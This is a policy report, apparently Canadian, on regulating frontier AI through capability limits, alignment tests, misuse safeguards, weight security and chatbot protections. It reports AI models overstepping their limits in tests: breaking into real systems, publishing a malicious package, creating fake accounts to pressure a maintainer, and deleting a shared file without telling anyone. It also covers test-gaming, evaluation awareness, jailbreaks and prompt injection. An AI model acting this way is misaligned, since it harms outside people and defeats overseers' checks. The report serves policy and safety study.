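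Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its limit for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's separate estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. If the limit is a doubling, that range includes values both below and above it. No one can observe how fast the company would have worked without AI, so even a much longer study would rely partly on guesswork.

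### Who should set the limits

As with the safety frameworks that California requires, the companies set these limits themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated limits for AI research and novel weapons. An update may be an improvement, since methods change quickly, but a company with a model nearly ready for sale is badly placed to judge whether it is. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it.

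The companies don't always decide in their own favour. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the protections, then released it on September 3. So far, when a model has crossed a limit of this kind, the company has strengthened the safeguards rather than kept the model off the market, so deciding that a model has crossed one is less of a setback for the company than it may sound.

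If a government set the limits in regulation, they would apply to reckless developers as well as careful ones. The best argument against this is that officials know less than the companies and change rules more slowly. Publishing the exact tests would also let developers train their models to pass them. Canada could address both problems by having regulations specify the harm, the type of user, the baseline and the unacceptable increase, while the regulator keeps the test tasks confidential and replaces them as they become less useful. Any number in the regulations would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be set before the developer saw its results.

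### What a Canadian rule could require now

Canada could already write fairly precise rules for two of the three domains. For the third, AI research, it could reasonably require developers to measure and report, but a fixed limit would be premature.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The model could double the share of non-experts who complete harmless stand-in tasks | The model breaks into a test network with a specified list of defences, without human help | None yet, only a duty to measure and report |
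| Comparison | Similar people using internet search without AI | None needed, though earlier models show the trend | The company's estimated pace without AI |
| What testers need | A version without safeguards and enough participants | A version without safeguards, several time budgets and a sealed network | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Still a matter of judgement | Whether the stand-in tasks predict success with a real weapon | Whether the test network resembles a real, defended one | How much of any speed-up is due to AI |

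The doubling in the first column is only an example. Parliament or the regulator would have to decide how much extra risk to accept, since experiments cannot determine that.

An eight-week laboratory trial for every release would be impractical, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The company already skips its most demanding tests for some models that don't advance the frontier. A rule could allow this if the developer ran a full uplift study whenever a model was clearly more capable than the last one it studied, and used cheaper question sets and agent tasks in between. A developer without a recent study would have to treat the model as having crossed the limit.

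The rule should also specify what developers report. For chemical and biological tests, researchers have drawn up STREAM, a checklist of what an outsider needs to judge a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* compares three model reports from spring 2025 with this checklist, and Gupta and colleagues note that no report has met the full standard. Canada could make a checklist like this compulsory at little cost. It should also require developers to report the version of the model tested, the time and computing budget for each task, the number of people in each group, and every task on which the model refused. Developers could send dangerous details only to the regulator.

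## Testing how the model behaves on its own

A capability test shows the most a model can do when testers push it, but not what it will do when someone gives it an ordinary job and leaves it alone. Two models with the same score might behave very differently when working on their own.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, including when it has a reason or a chance not to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts "respecting the limits it has been given" as part of this (AISI (2026)). Testers give the model a legitimate task, add an obstacle or a temptation, and record whether it oversteps its permissions, deceives people, cheats on the task, or continues despite evidence that it is doing harm. These tests are meant to measure willingness more than skill, so in one of them Anthropic deliberately made the necessary hacking easy.

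### Models that broke into real systems

Developers often test hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how four of its models attacked real organizations during such exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and the seven runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours each.

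The most alarming behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outsider's system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried to quit eight times, but a fault kept the session running and the model then broke into a stranger's computer.

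AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because of an incident in July, when it had deliberately given models internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

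Other companies' models have behaved similarly. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

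The damage was fairly small. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies checking new software. But the people affected had never agreed to take part, and nobody can take back stolen data. Those are good reasons to consider including alignment tests in the minimum requirements.

One could object that the circumstances were unusual. The models had been told to hack something, their safeguards were off, and some exercises had no permitted solution. The Record reported that AISI said its own design choices had enabled its incident "to some degree", though the incident was more severe than it had expected. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

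The objection has some force, but models also overstep without being told to hack. Anthropic built simulated software and data tasks that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. Anthropic's research on agents' misbehaviour also includes a case from outside testing. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

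### What the earlier tests missed

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The audit did not include a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one.

The company also chose between two versions of the model. One was trained on extra tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it hit a legitimate barrier. The other was not, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. A pass mark would probably not have changed the decision, since the two versions scored so similarly. A duty to explain the choice to a regulator might have changed it, although the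 regulator would have had the same weak evidence.

Anthropic learned much more afterwards by replaying parts of the incident with small changes. Just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in its written reasoning in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox at about the same rate, roughly 45%. Only an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

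Instructions also became less effective after a few steps. The model stopped 90% of the time when its most recent input was a reminder to stay within the task, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three steps earlier. A short test of whether a model obeys an instruction it has just received would therefore miss much of the problem.

A record showing that the target was a long-established business made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice on the target's system forbidding access cut the rate of engagement from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of the notice. Good alignment tests need to vary the instructions and the evidence separately, and run long enough for the effect of early warnings to fade.

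Testers also can't rely on a model's own account of what it believed or did. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, the company regretted relying on what the models had written about their beliefs. When it showed Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the surrounding task, the model judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Constantin reported that in AISI's separate tests of cheating on cyber tasks, most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked.

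### What the published figures measure

Each published rate of misbehaviour depends on the situations the testers built, so a figure means little without its design.

| Test | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox, reported by Pogorelec | Scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox; share in which the model used credentials or files from outside it | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
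| Impossible coding tasks, by Anthropic | Simulated tasks that need a boundary crossing; share of runs with an attempt | Mythos 5: 59%; Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution, by Anthropic | 150 simulated runs; share with at least one severely harmful act | Mythos 5: 82%; Mythos 5.1: 33%; Opus 5: 31% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks, by Gray Swan | 25 scenarios; average share of runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |

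*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5, which is encouraging. The result is also relevant to Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. But Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% is still high for something a model should never do, and how much it matters depends on how often the model would have the same opportunity in real work. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its hacking exercise arise in use.

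The results for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on the test. The model never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. The hacking rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A developer allowed to choose its own test could truthfully report either 0% or 33% for the same model.

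Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, tests 20 models for cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

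Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that a model that cheats on chores is a worse risk when the stakes are higher. This is the argument for including such minor cheating in a list of non-negotiable requirements. Anthropic has some experimental support for Cawley's claim. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat more, then put it in a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The altered model attacked in 38% of runs, and none of the eight production models did. Those eight included Mythos 5, however, so a clean result on this test would have been falsely reassuring.

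### How much a clean record proves

A developer might reply that its model passed every test. How reassuring that is depends partly on the number of tests. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of getting *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

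(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

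It is expensive to run tests long enough to resemble the incidents. At US$168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the British cyber range, 30,000 runs would cost about US$5 million. Even then, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not an especially demanding standard, because a model that did 10 million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

The number of different scenarios matters more than the total number of runs, because repeating one scenario doesn't produce the independent evidence that the formula assumes. A model that never cheated in 25 different scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones, even if the testers had repeated each scenario a thousand times.

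Even the larger samples help only if the tests resemble actual use. The formula works like an opinion poll, and a poll of Nova Scotians can't show a party how it is doing in Alberta. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about 1 in 23,500, as TechSpot reported. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including one of the six. By contrast, in AISI's July test, with the internet open, the rate of unsanctioned action was about 1 in 5.

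These rates differ almost 5,000-fold, partly because they come from different models and different definitions of misconduct. Many of the 141,006 runs may also never have given a model the chance to reach a real system. But a model's failure rate also varies with the work it is given, so a regulator can't rely on a single laboratory measurement to apply everywhere. Nobody has a representative sample of the work that customers will give a model that isn't on sale yet.

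### When the model recognises the test

The most serious threat to these results is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

At that rate, the model would state no suspicion of being tested in only about 12 of 300 runs. If all 12 were clean, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such runs would be about 22%, not the 1% that 300 clean runs would give. A developer would need about 7,500 clean runs to get 300 without stated suspicion. Even this calculation is optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the few situations that don't raise its suspicion may be unusual in other ways.

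A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and Anthropic has tried to measure when it does. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A regulator would most need to know how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour and in which direction, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of either.

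A model that suspects it is being tested may misbehave more or less than it would in use. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low if the model behaves better because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, and too high if it behaves worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every run with severe harm involved a model that had correctly described something in its surroundings as fake.

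This makes the improvement in newer models hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The same two explanations could apply to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, and both could be partly true.

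*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises developers against dismissing bad results because the model knew it was in a simulation. In simulated copies of the British incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies. Its advice seems right, because Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real ones.

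Better methods may not arrive in time to solve the problem. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Records from internal deployment would help, since staff give a model real work. But these records come from a single company, and no one can collect them until the model is in use.

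### A duty to test, with consequences for a bad result

A numerical pass mark would treat every developer alike and make it harder for companies to explain away a poor result. Some companies already hold themselves to a standard of this kind. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September after it fell short in alignment tests.

A general pass mark still cannot be justified. A limit of 5% would have passed Mythos 5.1 on the coding tasks and failed it on the hacking exercise. It would also reward models that recognise when they are being tested. A pass would not prove much either, since METR judged in October that even Anthropic's long risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

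Canada could justify a duty to test, disclose and explain. Such tests are practical. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in a simulated environment, so no real system was at risk. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI published that result on September 28, which was 25 days after the model went on sale. A Canadian regulator should get such results before a model is released.

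Disclosure alone wouldn't delay a release, so the duty should also require developers to hold a release when a model fails a specific kind of test. Testers would give the model an explicit limit at the start of a long task, such as a list of the only systems it may touch, and some tasks couldn't be completed within it. If the model did something severely harmful outside the limit, the developer would have to hold the release, investigate the cause and repeat the test after any fix. The regulator would review the developer's explanation of the cause before the release went ahead.

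A rule like this could punish careful developers, because the more runs a company does, the more likely it is to find a failure. The regulator should set a minimum number of runs and scenarios, write some of the scenarios itself, and keep those secret. Three hundred runs spread over many different situations would be a reasonable start for a large developer. A smaller company could do fewer if a public body supplied the rest.

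In addition to the details needed for capability tests, the developer's report should state how many distinct scenarios it used, which safeguards were off and whether an automated auditor was trying to provoke failures. It should separate results for runs in which the model suspected a test from those in which it didn't, and include full transcripts of severe failures for the regulator. It should also describe any version of the model that behaved better in testing but that the company decided not to release.

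## Safeguards against misuse and theft

A model that does exactly what its user asks is still dangerous if the user wants to attack a hospital network. Developers use several safeguards to prevent people from abusing dangerous capabilities, and these safeguards now matter a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, share an underlying model, so a buyer who gets past Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos.

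### The layers around a hosted model

Refusal training stops most people who openly ask for harmful help. It can fail against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse, or when a request looks like honest work. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese open-weight model by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser engine without an openly malicious purpose. Stricter refusals would not entirely solve this, because security staff do the same work to find out what needs fixing.

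Filters, or classifiers, are separate checks on what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that saves computing power. The first stage uses very little of it to check the model's internal activity in every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a slower, more thorough check. But filters work well only on the subjects they cover. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model whose protections against biological misuse took AISI's testers about five hours to break, while its protections against other harmful requests took about 10 minutes.

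Account checks let a developer give customers different levels of access. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI also gave the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Anthropic and Google also put their strongest hacking configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Limited access fails when an approved customer loses a password or employs somebody dishonest. It also leaves out defenders who haven't been approved, and small-town water utilities are unlikely to be among the first who are.

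Monitoring means checking for signs of abuse across many conversations, including after they end. It works fairly well against hacking, because an attack usually takes many steps and the developer can suspend the account partway through. It is much weaker against someone seeking weapons instructions, who may need only one answer.

People without an account can also misuse a model by hijacking someone else's agent. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them while doing its owner's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of these attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%, which means about one in 480 still succeeded.

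Safeguards are more effective together than any of them is alone. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a filter caught 95% of the requests that got past Astra's refusals (a hypothetical figure), about 0.4% of attempts would succeed. Someone who could try 100 times would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once, but if the developer suspended the account after 10 attempts, the chance would be about 4%. The real chances are probably higher, because attackers learn from their failures and a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the filter.

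OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

### Attacking the safeguards before release

Testing a model against a fixed list of harmful prompts is easy, but real attackers change their approach when something doesn't work. OpenAI therefore also uses automated attackers that adapt over several turns. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. These tests leave out the production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection.

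Human experts can attack the whole system, usually by looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI has found one in every system it tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the time its experts needed, and Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

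Davies credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, because a company that spends nothing on safeguards can't expect them to improve as its models do.

Seven hours of expert work would deter a curious teenager but probably not a determined group, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can send it to others in seconds. An outsider may find the job harder than AISI did, though. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. An outsider would have none of this help and might lose their account before finishing. But in February AISI announced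 an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

Offering bounties attracts many more hours of testing. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic recruited attackers through the company HackerOne and gave them ten harmless questions that stood in for questions about weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None found a universal jailbreak that got most of the answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

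OpenAI offered US$25,000 this spring for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology safety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The offer covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop app. If nobody claims such a prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may be too small to interest the best attackers.

A Canadian rule could instead set an attack budget that specifies the number of hours, the attackers' skills and access, the list of target requests, and what counts as success. The number of hours has to be realistic. Requiring models to withstand 100 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak would probably have kept every model AISI has tested off the market. The best-protected systems could meet a five-hour requirement, which would still exclude those that break in 10 minutes.

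However, the result of a single attack would depend too much on luck. If experts need seven hours on average to break a system, and are equally likely to succeed at any moment, the system would survive a five-hour attack only about half the time. The regulator should use several teams and judge the system by the typical time they take to break it.

It should also measure false alarms, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets a useful example by reporting both how often each system refused real users' requests in its first week and the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack attempts.

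### Keeping the weights from thieves

These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, account checks or monitoring, and can train away the refusals. As SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, the developer may never notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

The usual standard for measuring how well a developer protects its model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer can withstand.

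| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular's summary of the same name. The higher security levels require keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people near them, and tightly controlling the programs that use them. Developers have sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI.

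Limits on outgoing data also help, because the model's files are large. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Copying that at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer some time to notice.

The same speaker said no public statement shows where the companies stand on this scale. They tend to describe individual measures instead. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them, and in August it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop sophisticated criminals but did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, which corresponds roughly to level 3.

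An inspection team can test how well the security measures work together by trying to steal a dummy file. An outsider can't judge this from a list of the measures alone. Canada could require level 3, confirmed by such an inspection, for any model that crosses the weapons or hacking limits.

Requiring level 5 now would come close to a ban. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that would meet level 5, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Level 3 leaves a serious gap because foreign states are among the most likely thieves. For now, though, the law can probably require only reasonable effort against them.

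A competitor or a foreign government could also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. An inspector therefore could not certify that these methods were safe from theft.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, it removes the same safeguards that a theft would, and anyone can get a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this loss is permanent.

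The best open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability as of December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count from the closed models' public releases, and companies may have had equally good models privately before then.

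The lag in hacking seems to be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5, which attacked real systems during tests, dates from June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone can now download a model with roughly the same hacking ability as Mythos 5.

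Open-weight models already make some attacks cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases for about US$1,000 each.

The case for openness is still strong, partly because it gives Canadian users more control. A hospital in Halifax that downloads a model can run it on its own servers and keep patient records there, and no American company can change the model or switch it off. Researchers can study its internal workings, which some safety research requires. Competition also holds down prices. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about US$46 with GLM-5.2 and US$85 with a closed model of similar ability.

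Canada could also build its own model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points to Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Relying on downloaded Chinese models would give Canada less independence because, although nobody can take back the copies, Canadians would still need Moonshot or Z.ai to publish the next version.

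Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, at least where attackers can use a fix before users receive it.

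Stricter testing before publication would preserve most of these benefits. The hospital doesn't need a model that can help make a pathogen, and a rule that restricted only models above the weapons and hacking limits would not affect most open-weight releases. Hacking is the harder case because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, and models acquire that skill as they get better at programming. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, the best of them will soon reach any hacking limit that today's closed models cross. The rule would then restrict all of the most capable open-weight models, and Parliament should acknowledge that drawback when it sets the limit.

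The United States has so far not restricted these models. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover them, and Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban but decided against it. An article in Just Security that month proposed measurable standards that both open and closed models would have to pass. Both should meet the same limit on harm, but testing their safeguards in the same way would be misleading. GLM-5.2 held up moderately well against public jailbreaks, but the US center warned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Testers should therefore evaluate an open-weight model after removing its refusals and making a reasonable attempt to train it for the harmful task.

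A developer may argue that its model adds no risk because an equally capable one is already available. The regulator should accept this argument only when tests show no meaningful gain in dangerous ability over a model already in circulation. Stopping a Toronto company from publishing a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would protect nobody. But the argument does not hold for a model that is only slightly better, for the same reason that capability tests need a fixed baseline.

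A delay between hosting a model and publishing its weights would also help. Moonshot already does this, and released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a month before its weights. British and American testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before that earlier model's weights came out. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 browser tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

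Moonshot then published the weights. That may have been reasonable given how Kimi K3 performed, but the testers could not have stopped the release if the results had been worse. Canada could require a hosted period of perhaps 60 days and allow developers to publish the weights only if the model stayed below the limits.

### Conditions and duties of care

Some of these safeguards can become pass-or-fail conditions for developers. The rest depend on judgement, so for those the law can impose only a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps that a regulator or court may review later.

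| Safeguard | Possible condition for release | Left to a duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Expert teams typically need at least a set number of hours to get a set list of answers, and false alarms stay below a limit | Resisting techniques that nobody has tried yet |
| Account checks and limited access | The developer verifies every customer who gets a version with looser safeguards | Deciding whom to trust |
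| Monitoring | The developer catches test accounts that imitate attackers within a set time | Spotting new kinds of abuse |
| Weight security | An outside team confirms RAND's level 3 | Resisting states and protecting know-how |
| Open weights | The model stays below the limits with its safeguards removed, or adds nothing to what is already available | Anticipating what others will build with it |

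The regulator could open the test accounts without warning the staff who monitor for abuse, which would show how well the monitoring works on an ordinary day.

A jailbreak found after release should not be an offence in itself because, judging by AISI's record, every developer would be guilty. The law could require developers to report serious jailbreaks to the regulator and fix them within a few days. OpenAI already runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks, so a large company could realistically meet such a deadline. The developer of an open-weight model never could, which is another reason to do the stricter tests before publication.

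## Protecting children and people in crisis

The safeguards closest to becoming Canadian law would protect children and people in crisis who use chatbots. The government proposed them in Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after someone who had used ChatGPT committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Tumbler Ridge and the lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, the attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025 without telling anyone. Ann O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained in a letter to AI minister Evan Solomon that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had considered telling the police, but they found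 no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its reporting criteria more flexible and would report the first account if it came up today.

Much less is certain about what ChatGPT told her. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had given her tactical advice about mass killings and had explained how to get around its safeguards by calling a request fictional. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. The RCMP was still investigating at the time.

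A California judge has ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT in lawsuits by victims, families and the B.C. government (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), so the public may soon be able to read them. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The transcripts can't show whether that is true, because it depends on what the police would have done.

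Other lawsuits concern suicide. Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). In the United States, a Florida mother sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025. These are allegations, and they don't establish how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis without a chatbot, and some may have got help from it, but the estimate indicates how often a chatbot could make a crisis better or worse.

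### What Bill C-34 would require

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers a chatbot if people in Canada can reach it through a public website or app and it can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The company doesn't have to market it as a companion, so the definition probably includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition excludes models that only chosen organizations can use, such as Claude Mythos, and models that people download and run offline. Duties would apply only to services with more users than a threshold set by cabinet, and to smaller services that cabinet designated because they posed a significant risk of harm.

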